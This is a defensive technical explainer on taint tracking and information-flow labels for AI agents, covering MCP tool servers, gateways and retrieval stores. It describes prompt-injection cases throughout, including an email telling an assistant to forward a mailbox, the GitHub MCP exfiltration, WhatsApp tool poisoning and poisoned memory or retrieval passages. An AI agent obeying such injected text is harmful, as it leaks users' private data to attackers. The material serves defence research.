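# Taint tracking in AI agents: following untrusted content through context windows, retrieval stores, memory and tool servers

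## AI agents, untrusted text and taint tracking

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, which are functions that read email, search the web, edit files, run code or send messages. The model picks a tool and its arguments, and the program runs the tool. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user. A stranger can write a web page, an email or a comment on a document that contains text the model follows as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result.

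Taint tracking is one defence. The program marks data from untrusted sources when it enters, carries the mark over to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the mark before any action that could do harm. The technique is decades older than language models and is a form of information-flow control, which enforces rules about where labelled data may go and what it may influence.

### The agent loop

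Most agents run the same cycle. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exchange between a model and the program that hosts it. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies either with prose, which ends the cycle, or with a tool call in a structured format that the program can parse. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model's context window is all the text it receives at one step. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, and in the simplest agents it just passes on whatever the model requests.

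Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The run goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the request and the tool descriptions.
2. The model requests a call to the email-reading tool.
3. The program fetches the emails and appends them to the conversation. One of them comes from an outsider and contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address.
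4. The program sends the enlarged conversation to the model.
5. The model requests a call to the email-sending tool.

The last request normally contains a summary and the manager's address, but a successful injection replaces them with the user's private mail and the attacker's address. Either way, the request is well-formed and calls a tool that the user has authorised. The model never accesses the mailbox directly; the program executes or refuses the call, so a defence can act at that point.

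In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The program records where each piece of text came from by storing the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the request, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for results. Before every query, it joins the list into a single string, where only a few marker tokens among thousands of others indicate the roles. Everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*), and models will follow instructions anywhere in that sequence, whether they came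 from the operator or someone else.

Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, in which somebody types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program pastes them into a query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous and points out that SQL injection can be properly fixed. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the user's value, so the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether people would call that text "instruction" or "data".

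Developers can train models to prioritize instructions over data, mark data with special formatting, or run a detector over incoming text. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks less likely, but doubts that any of them will end the problem. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. He advises putting deterministic safeguards outside the model to constrain what the system can do.

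*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, close to the example above, a user asks about urgent emails, and text in a fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark a critical deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

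The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and make no claim about how often attacks succeed in practice. The models tested also date from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, though it also describes the model as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Still, attacks on even the most resistant model in the competition succeeded an average of once in 200 attempts, and successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which matters because an attacker who can send one email can usually send 200.

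### Three risky ingredients

An injected instruction can do damage only through the agent's own capabilities. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant gets all three from a single account, since the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send email. The external channel is often less obvious than email, because a tool that fetches a web address, loads an image or shows the user a link can also pass stolen text to an attacker.

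Users can easily assemble the combination by accident because they freely mix tool servers from different suppliers. A tool server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Sometimes a single server provides the whole combination. In a case from May 2025, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues (which an attacker can file), open the user's private repositories, and publish pull requests.

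Willison tells users to avoid the combination. He is suspicious of filters whose vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. But an email assistant that may not read incoming mail, or may not send any, loses most of its use. A less drastic remedy is to track which parts of the combination are present at a given moment. David C quotes a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. To apply such a rule, a program has to know at every step whose information the model has been processing, which taint tracking records.

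### Sources, sinks and labels

In ordinary software, taint tracking follows values through a program from a source, where untrusted or secret data enters, to a sink, an operation where that data could do harm. In a web application, the source might be a form field and the sink a database query. The tracker marks the field's value, copies the mark to every variable the program computes from it, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches the query.

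Agents need different lists of sources and sinks. According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of the software that runs agents, existing analysers for JavaScript and TypeScript typically look for web request parameters flowing into queries, shell commands or redirects, whereas an agent's sources include retrieved documents, tool outputs and the arguments the model writes for its own tool calls. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) define a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, such as one that reads email, and a sink as any tool that may have a security-relevant effect when called, such as one that sends email or executes code.

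The simplest label is a single mark, tainted or clean. The general theory of labels dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, bound every storage object in a system to a security class. Her model adds a flow relation, written →, which states between which classes information may pass, and an operator ⊕, which gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. When a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, security requires that

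class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning showed that under modest assumptions the classes form a lattice. In this partial order, any two classes have a least upper bound, which is the lowest class into which both may flow. The operator ⊕, usually called the join, gives this bound. Most of the assumptions require the flow rules to be consistent. For instance, if data may pass from A to B and from B to C, a ban on passing it directly from A to C would achieve nothing, because a program could send it through B.

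The lattice also reduces bookkeeping. Several inputs may each flow into b exactly when their join may, so a system can store one label per object and make one comparison per operation, however many ancestors the data has. But the label does not show which ancestor was responsible for it. That requires provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from.

Agent designs use two kinds of label. An integrity label states whether data is trusted or untrusted, or who may have written it. A confidentiality label states who may read it. Costa and colleagues define a simple form and a richer form of each:

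| | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level label | trusted or untrusted | public or secret |
| Join of two levels | trusted with untrusted gives untrusted | public with secret gives secret |
| Label as a set of people | everyone who may have written the data | everyone who may read the data |
| Join of two sets | union | intersection |

The join always takes the more restrictive result. It therefore takes the union of the two inputs' writers, since any of them may have influenced the output, and the intersection of their readers, since only people cleared for both inputs may read it. A system can carry the integrity and confidentiality labels as a pair, with (trusted, public) at the bottom of the lattice and (untrusted, secret) at the top.

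### Two checks before an action

Labels restrict an agent only through a separate component, the policy engine, which compares them with a set of rules before each tool call. Later designs build on two rules that Costa and colleagues call fundamental.

The integrity rule applies to tool calls with consequential effects, such as paying, sending, deleting or running code. An agent may make such a call only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. Formally, the call and its arguments each have a label, and the join of all these labels must be trusted.

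The confidentiality rule allows a call only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. If an argument's label permits readers S and the channel delivers to recipients R, then R must be a subset of S.

In the email example, the user's request starts out trusted. Once the program appends the fetched emails, the whole context becomes untrusted, and only people who could read every one of those emails are permitted to read it. The request to forward the mailbox to an outside address then breaks both rules. Rewording the malicious sentence doesn't help an attacker, because neither rule depends on its wording.

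The confidentiality rule alone would stop an injected instruction from leaking anything to an outsider, but the instruction could still delete mail or send a misleading message to a colleague. With only the integrity rule, private data could reach someone who isn't a permitted reader, but only if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context, which a designer can take to be what the user intended. Security researchers call this second arrangement robust declassification, and declassification means deliberately letting secret data be read more widely.

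The confidentiality rule also catches leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but not yet cleared to see them. After the agent reads both emails, the permitted readers of anything it drafts are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send the draft to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

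Labels let a program test for the condition Willison warned about. Microsoft's treatment of the GitHub case labels issues from public repositories as untrusted and content from private repositories as private. A policy stops an agent from posting to a public channel if its context contains both kinds of content. The policy doesn't interrupt an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones.

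In the email example, the user wanted a summary sent to the manager. By the time the model requests that call, the context contains the outsider's email, so the integrity rule blocks the summary along with the theft. This is over-tainting, where labels spread so widely that they block harmless actions too. One response is to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context, as Costa and colleagues do in their system FIDES. Another is to deliberately relax labels, through declassification or through endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted.

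### Explicit and implicit flow

Data can influence an outcome without anyone copying it. Denning called copying, and computing one value from another, explicit flow. She called it implicit flow when a value decides which operations run. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate the second with two statements, where x is either 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

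At the end y equals x, so anyone who reads y learns the value of x. This happens even though no statement assigns x to y and, when x is 1, the second assignment does not run.

Agents have both explicit and implicit flows. If the outsider's sentences turn up in the summary, quoted or reworded, the flow is explicit. If the outsider's email causes the assistant to forward the mailbox, the flow is implicit, because the forwarded messages are the user's own and need not contain any of the attacker's text. Cai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email posing as company policy leads an agent to forward later messages to an attacker. They define implicit influence by whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments if the source had returned neutral content. If it would not, and no fragment of the source appears in the arguments, the source exerted implicit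 control. One attack can involve both flows. When the agent copies an address from the malicious email into the recipient field, that flow is explicit, while the email's influence on the decision to forward is implicit.

Designers of ordinary systems found ways to handle implicit flow. Denning describes Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that attaches a label to the program counter, the register that holds the machine's place in the program. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the label of the branch condition into the counter's label, and everything the program writes inside the branch must respect the resulting label. The machine restores the old label when the program leaves the branch.

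A language model has no visible point at which a branch ends, and any sentence in its context may affect any later output. Costa and colleagues therefore label each model response with the join of the labels of everything the model received, as if a branch opened when the first untrusted email arrived and never closed. This protects the integrity check against hidden influence, but someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer a little about secret data.

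Some excess caution is unavoidable even for ordinary programs. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether one variable can influence another, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Their own method therefore rejects some safe programs. For example, it reports a flow from z to y in `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, although the assignment can never execute.

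### From memory addresses to language

Classical taint trackers such as TaintDroid, which was built for Android phones, monitor memory locations, registers and variables. When a program moves a marked value from one address to another, the mark moves with it. Cai and colleagues give three reasons why this approach does not carry over to agents.

The most obvious obstacle to tracking untrusted text is rewording. A model that summarises or translates an email produces new text, which may share no phrase with the original and still convey what the attacker wanted. In one test case, built on the open-source research agent GPT-Researcher, material from a web page was polished and paraphrased in the final memo, leaving no exact string to match. Tracking the arithmetic inside the model would not help either. Each token the model produces can depend on all the tokens before it, so the tracker would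 end up marking everything as untrusted.

Decisions hidden inside a language model are even harder to track. In an ordinary program, a tracker can attach a label at an `if` statement. In a language model, the equivalent choice happens somewhere in the network's weights, and a log of tool calls records only the outcome.

Agents also read text from retrieval stores and memory. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which software fetches passages into the context window. Agent memory is the notes that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Text can stay in either for days, and a label that existed only while the agent was running is gone when the agent reads the text again. In another of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast on day one and uses it in a report on day four. By then, a tracker confined to a single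 session has no record of where the forecast came from.

Other logging tools fill this gap only in part, because they record different relations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that the same retrieved passage is called evidence in attribution research, context in retrieval research and a taint source in security. Attribution links a claim to the passages that support it. Taint tracking must identify what influenced an action, which may be different text. For example, a false note in an agent's memory may cause a payment without supporting any claim in the final answer. Similarly, an agent can produce a summary that accurately cites four project emails during a run that a fifth email hijacked.

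## Labelling what tool servers send

To label data by origin, a program needs a record of where each tool gets its data and who can write to that source. In published designs, this record comes from the agent's developer, the server that supplies the tool, or a gateway between the agent and its servers.

### What a tool server sends

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools. A supplier writes one server, and any compatible agent can use it through a component called the client. The specification's page on this subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the exchange:

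1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. It may add a schema for the result and annotations about the tool's behaviour.
3. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the call to the server.
4. The server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model.

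Tool definitions and results both enter the context window, since the model needs the definitions to choose a tool, but they often have different authors. The server's developer writes the definitions, while a result can contain text from anyone who can email the user or open an issue. A definition also arrives before the agent calls any tool and stays available for every later choice. Error messages add more server text, because clients are supposed to pass them to the model so it can correct a bad call.

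None of this text arrives with an integrity label, because the protocol doesn't define one. A server may annotate the items in a result, but only with their intended audience, their priority and the time they last changed. Tools, calls and results also have a free-form metadata field, `_meta`, which Microsoft's prototypes use to send labels. Clients that don't recognise the labels can still use the server.

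### Labels written by the agent's developer

In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental version of Costa and colleagues' FIDES system in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an example agent that sorts incoming GitHub issues. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post comments.

The developer labels data with a few lines of code in the tool that fetches it. The issue-reading tool marks every issue as untrusted, because anyone could have written it. It also checks whether the repository is public and marks the issue public or private to match. A layer of software around the tool calls then propagates the labels. The framework's confidentiality scale has a third level, above private, for personal data and credentials.

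The framework's documentation, also from Microsoft, gives three ways to set a label, in order of priority:

- The tool attaches a label to each item it returns, so a single call can return both trusted and untrusted items.
- The developer declares one integrity label for everything the tool returns. This suits a tool that fetches data from an outside service.
- If the developer does neither, the result takes the join of the labels on the call's arguments. This suits a tool that only transforms its input, such as a summariser.

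The tool's developer is well placed to label its output, because the tool's code can look up facts at run time, such as whether a repository is public, and outsiders cannot alter the label.

Unlabelled tools are the weak point. According to the launch post, the framework treats their output as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. The documentation instead gives the default as untrusted and public and describes it as failing closed, but that is true only of integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the contents still count as public, and the confidentiality check won't stop the agent from posting them. Developers can change both defaults. They can also run the agent with enforcement switched off and check the log for calls that the policy would have blocked. The log shows where labels are too strict, but it doesn't reveal a missing "private"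 label.

The developer also has to be able to edit the tool. In Microsoft's example, each tool is a Python function in the developer's own program. With a third-party server, the code that determines whether a repository is public runs on someone else's machine, and the agent's developer sees only what the server returns.

### Labels declared by the server

The supplier of a server knows what its tools do, and since March 2025 MCP has let servers describe this in tool annotations. In a blog post from March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers set out the four hints about behaviour and what a client might do with each:

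| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy things as well as add them | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

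A client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no annotations as the riskiest kind. However, many servers provide no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Most of the hints help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call. Only `openWorldHint` has much to do with where the output comes from. Its meaning depends on the deployment, because "outside" could mean outside the company network or outside the user's computer. The maintainers consider it safest to treat anything that counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

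Microsoft shows how a client could derive labels from these hints without extra code for each tool. The client assumes that all of a call's arguments may flow into the result. It labels results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private, so an inaccurate hint can lead to a wrong label.

The hints may be false. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, and the protocol doesn't check the declaration against what the tool does. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and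 let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed, so the requirement protects users less than it appears to.

A hint also applies to the whole tool, whatever the arguments. A file manager that can both read and delete has to declare itself destructive, so the client may ask for confirmation even when the agent only wants to read. Sam Morrow of GitHub, posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposed letting clients send the intended arguments to the server before a call and get back hints for that particular use. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal.)

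Morrow also wrote SEP-1913 with Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It would extend annotations from tools to the data they return. A server could mark a response as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious, and state where the data came from. It could also mark individual items in a mixed response, such as a page of search results. Calls would carry the same marks, so a server could check what kind of data had gone into a request.

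The proposal includes rules for carrying the marks forward. According to the maintainers' summary (Model Context Protocol, 2026), sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, true-or-false hints combine by union, and the record of sources accumulates. These rules work like Denning's join. Once the email assistant has read a private message, the session stays marked private even if the next tool returns only a weather forecast.

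Labels on responses would help most when the server is trustworthy but some of its data may come from attackers. GitHub, for example, runs its own server and knows which repositories are public, while an attacker who writes an issue controls its text but not its label. Microsoft and GitHub have built an optional version of this labelling, and Microsoft uses the labels to defend against the GitHub attack. This version also labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, even though an employee can paste an outsider's text into a private repository.

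SEP-1913 offers no protection against a dishonest server, because the server still writes the labels. It could label an injected instruction as harmless, just as it can now label a destructive tool as read-only. The maintainers advise clients to treat annotations as one input among several and to rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

### SEP-1913 after the July 2026 revision

SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to study it and several related proposals. The charter names Morrow and Reichel as facilitators and lists as an open question whether tool responses should have annotations at all. That month, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, had an open request, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, to add a Python reference implementation. It includes a mock clinic server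 whose eight tools carry the proposed labels.

The 28 July 2026 revision of the specification did not adopt the proposal. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not mention tool annotations, and SEP-1913 is absent from the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October. For now, a server can label its responses only in `_meta`, using its own field names, which ordinary clients will not recognise.

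The revision's main security changes concern authorisation, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server on someone's behalf. When an authorisation server identifies itself in a response, the client must now check that identity before continuing. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this fixes a flaw that let clients confuse one authorisation server with another. Clients also may no longer reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another. The revision deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, an older way for clients to register themselves, in favour of published metadata documents. These changes help establish which client is calling which server and with what permission, but an authorised call to a trustworthy mail server can still return an email containing an injection.

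The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now self-contained. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket, for instance, returns an identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. SEP-1913's rule is that sensitivity never decreases during a session, but the protocol no longer defines a session, so the client has to decide where one begins and ends.

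### Labels added by a gateway

A gateway lets an organisation label tools that it did not write. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), presents one called SAMOS. The user enters SAMOS in the agent's configuration in place of the individual servers, and the gateway offers all their tools as one list. Every MCP call then passes through the gateway, and the planner needs no changes.

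SAMOS labels tools instead of individual pieces of data, because Ntousakis considers data labels hard to maintain at scale. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality level for what it reads and another for where it writes. A tool that reads private repositories has a high read level, and one that writes to public repositories has a low write level. The tool's developer or the deployment's administrator supplies these levels. The gateway also keeps a level for the session, which starts low unless the user chooses otherwise, and updates it with every tool call.

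Ntousakis works through the May 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server. The user asks the agent to handle the open issues in a public repository, and the gateway marks the session as low when the agent fetches them. One issue contains instructions to collect information from the user's other repositories. When the agent tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the read.

This is stricter than Denning's model, which would allow the read, raise the session's level and then block any attempt to publish. The SAMOS rule would also stop a user who legitimately wants to check a public bug report against private code. Ntousakis suggests handling some tasks that mix levels by opening a separate session with another agent, but leaves this to future work.

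The example also shows that one label can't always cover a whole tool, because GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests two solutions. The server could return the repository's classification with each result, which requires changing the server. Alternatively, the server's developer could split the tool into a public and a private version, but the gateway would then depend on the planner to pick the right one.

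The GitHub case is the only evidence for SAMOS. Ntousakis does not report attack success rates or how many legitimate tasks the gateway interrupts. The design also assumes that the tools behave correctly. Its labels cover confidentiality but not integrity, so an injected instruction to vandalise a public repository would not break its confidentiality rules.

*PrISM*, a Princeton senior thesis (Anderson, 2026), describes a proxy of the same name that does track integrity. It sits in the same position and enforces a strict taint-tracking policy. Anderson tested it on InjecAgent, a dataset of indirect prompt injection attacks, where it cut the worst-case attack success rate from 67.75% to 0.13% but also reduced what the agent could do autonomously. A strict integrity rule should produce a low attack success rate, but it also over-taints, so the loss of useful work matters at least as much in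 judging PrISM as the drop in successful attacks.

Microsoft's experimental gateway supports finer labels but takes more work to set up. For each tool, someone has to define the structure of its results, write a Python function that derives their labels from the arguments' labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which cover mail and Teams.

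A gateway can label only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes anything built into the agent, such as a shell. It also has to track which server each tool belongs to. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the name a server gives itself doesn't guarantee its identity. A gateway that looked up labels by tool name alone could give an unknown server's tool the label meant for a trusted one. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to the tool's name.

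Under the July revision, HTTP requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can apply a rule about a whole tool without parsing the message. The gateway still has to read a result to apply a label that depends on its contents.

### One label for an email, or several

A tool that reads an email returns several pieces of information at once, and they don't all come from the same place. Suppose the user's mail provider has authenticated the sender's address, meaning it has checked that the message really came from the domain in the address. The email's labels might then look like this:

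| Part of the email | Who determines it | Integrity with one label | Integrity with a label per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | The sender, with a check by the mail provider | untrusted | trusted |
| Time received | The mail provider | untrusted | trusted |
| Sender's display name | The sender | untrusted | untrusted |
| Subject | The sender | untrusted | untrusted |
| Body | The sender | untrusted | untrusted |

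"Trusted" here means that the address correctly identifies where the message came from, not that the sender is honest. Without authentication, the sender could have forged the address, so it deserves no more trust than the body.

If the user asks the assistant to reply to the manager's latest message, the assistant copies an address from it into the recipient field. A single label makes that address untrusted, so the integrity rule blocks the reply, whereas a label on each field allows the address to count as a trusted argument.

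That advantage disappears once the planner reads the body, because anything it writes afterwards, including a copied address, is untrusted again. Labels on fields are therefore most useful in designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner. Microsoft plans to combine field labels with hiding untrusted text, so that the planner sees a result's structure and harmless fields but not the rest.

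In Microsoft's prototype, a label can apply to any part of a result or call. Labels identify these parts using JSONPath, a notation for pointing to parts of a structured document, in which `$` means the whole document and `$.from` means its "from" field. A label on the whole applies to every field inside it that has no label of its own. For the email above, one label could mark the whole message as untrusted, and two more could mark the address and the time as trusted. In one of Microsoft's examples, a call to post in a Teams channel is labelled untrusted and public as a whole, but the text of the message is labelled as trusted and readable by only two named people.

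Other designs are coarser. In the Agent Framework example, the issue-reading tool returns the title, body and author as one piece of text with one label, so the author's username is labelled untrusted along with the body. Because the framework labels items, a developer who wants to treat the username differently has to return it as a separate item. GitHub's server labels each result as a whole, and SAMOS labels only the tool.

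Labelling each field also only works if the tool's result is divided into fields. MCP lets a server return structured data and publish a schema for it, but doesn't require either. A server that returns structured data is also supposed to send the same content as plain text, for older clients. If the client gives the model the text copy, the address and the body are in one string, and a single label has to cover both.

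### Poisoned tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker who runs a tool server puts instructions in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this against a WhatsApp user in April 2025. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes how a tool posing as a harmless "random fact of the day" service caused the agent to leak the user's entire message history through a different tool, which the user had also approved. The model followed the instructions in the description, so the researchers did not have to exploit a software flaw.

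A tracker that labels only tool results would miss the tool's description. Costa and colleagues assume in FIDES that tool descriptions are trusted. This is reasonable for the issue-sorting agent, whose developer wrote each description in the same file as the code. When a third party supplies the server, the assumption means treating its descriptions as if the developer had written them.

The harm a poisoned tool description can do when it is labelled trusted depends on the policy. Microsoft's sample rule for posting in Teams enforces robust declassification, so it allows any message that the agent composed in a trusted context. If the agent has not yet read anything untrusted, the rule therefore allows the attacker's message. A rule that always checked whether the recipients may read the data would still stop a leak of private material. In the WhatsApp case, even an integrity rule might have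 helped by accident, because reading the message history, which contains text from other people, would have made the context untrusted.

Labelling third-party tool descriptions as untrusted does not solve the problem, because the descriptions enter the context at the start. The whole conversation would then be untrusted before the user's first request, and the integrity rule would block every consequential action.

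PrISM handles tool descriptions separately, with a detector. Anderson adapted PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model looks for injected instructions, to screen them. It generalised to poisoned descriptions much better than Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Anderson compared three models as detectors and found GPT-5.4-mini the most cost-effective and accurate. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.985, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned description as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98.5% of the time. Even so, an attacker can keep rewording a description until it passes the detector, a tactic that would not remove an email's taint label.

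A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. MCP allows the list of tools to change, and a server can notify clients to fetch it again. Since July, MCP has not allowed the list to differ between connections or to change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Servers can still update their descriptions within this rule, and a malicious server can ignore it, so an inspection at installation covers only the text the server sent then.

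Ntousakis recommends running each server in a container with only the permissions it needs. A server that adds numbers, for example, needs no access to files or the network. This restricts a malicious server's own code, but in the WhatsApp demonstration the messages were sent out through another tool, which had a legitimate reason to access them.

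## Keeping labels on documents in retrieval stores

When an agent searches a company's documents, the search tool returns passages that another program copied into a retrieval store days or months earlier. The tool can label a passage correctly only if the store still has a record of who wrote it and who may read it.

### How a passage loses its label

A document usually reaches the model in five steps:

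1. An indexer, a program that copies documents from wherever people keep them, splits each one into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. The store saves the vector, the text and any other fields the developer has defined.
4. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the store returns the passages with the closest vectors.
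5. The program puts these passages into the context window, and the language model answers from them.

Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). None of the steps requires a document to have a recorded author or an access list (the people and groups who may read it). According to *ContextNest* (2026), the standard design does not track authorship, control versions or detect tampering after a document enters the store, so each deployment has to add these functions itself.

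Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, a service that can index a company's SharePoint files, shows how a file's access list can be lost even when the developer wants to keep it. SharePoint files inherit permissions from their site, library and folder, so the indexer has to work out the final list for each file. The indexer ignores some restrictions, including SharePoint's information management policies. When it splits a file, it copies the list onto every passage only if the developer has configured it to, and some of its processing features drop the list. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* also gives a limit of 1,000 access-list entries for a SharePoint file and 32 for a file in Azure Data Lake Storage, and warns that the service may not enforce permissions beyond the limit.

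An access list also supplies only one of the two kinds of label a taint tracker needs. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system the company's engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive files. The sample code saves three fields for each passage: the text, the permitted users and the permitted groups. These are enough for a confidentiality label, but no field records who wrote the passage, so the store cannot supply an integrity label.

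The vectors need protection as well, because attackers can reconstruct a passage's text from its vector. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems, some of which deal with this attack. In one kind of index, vectors marked as deleted stayed in place, and attackers could recover text from them until someone rebuilt the index.

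### Many writers and changing permissions

A company may keep its source code in hundreds of repositories, each with its own access rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single index over all of them combines material that those rules were meant to separate. Searching the index does not restore the separation. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. A store ranks documents by how well they match the question, so another department's confidential file comes first if it matches best.

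Permissions also change after indexing. For files in Azure Data Lake Storage, Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* warns that the index keeps serving the old permissions until someone triggers a new crawl. The May 2026 preview version of the SharePoint indexer picks up changes to a file's own permissions on its next run, but it still misses changes that files inherit from a folder or site unless an administrator asks for a refresh. In the engineers' system, a user who had lost access to a document could still see its contents until the next scheduled run, and the customer accepted that delay.

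Group membership can go stale separately. Azure looks up the user's groups when a query arrives. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Amazon's Bedrock works out a user's groups from data it crawled earlier, so someone who has left a group may keep that group's access for a while.

### Planted passages

Similarity search gives outsiders some control over what the agent reads. An attacker who can add a document and guess a likely question can write a passage that resembles the question, and the store will tend to return it.

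Early experiments used carefully optimised text. AgentPoison, from 2024, planted examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base and tied them to a trigger phrase. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) puts its success rate at 82% for getting the planted material retrieved and 62.6% for producing the intended effect. PoisonedRAG optimised its texts against the retriever and succeeded about 90% of the time with five malicious texts per question.

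Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found that an attacker doesn't need to optimise anything. The experiment used an agent's memory store, which retrieves by similarity, as a document collection does. For each of 120 questions about long chat histories, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language and reused the question's wording. These false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the store. For every question, all three appeared among the 15 passages retrieved, and one of them ranked first. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

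The store also screened new entries for malicious content. In a separate test, this screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it let through all 360 false exchanges. The false exchanges contained no instructions, and a filter can't detect that a stated count of 15 playlists should be 20 unless it already has the correct count. An integrity label would mark both false statements and injected instructions, as long as the store recorded that they came from outside.

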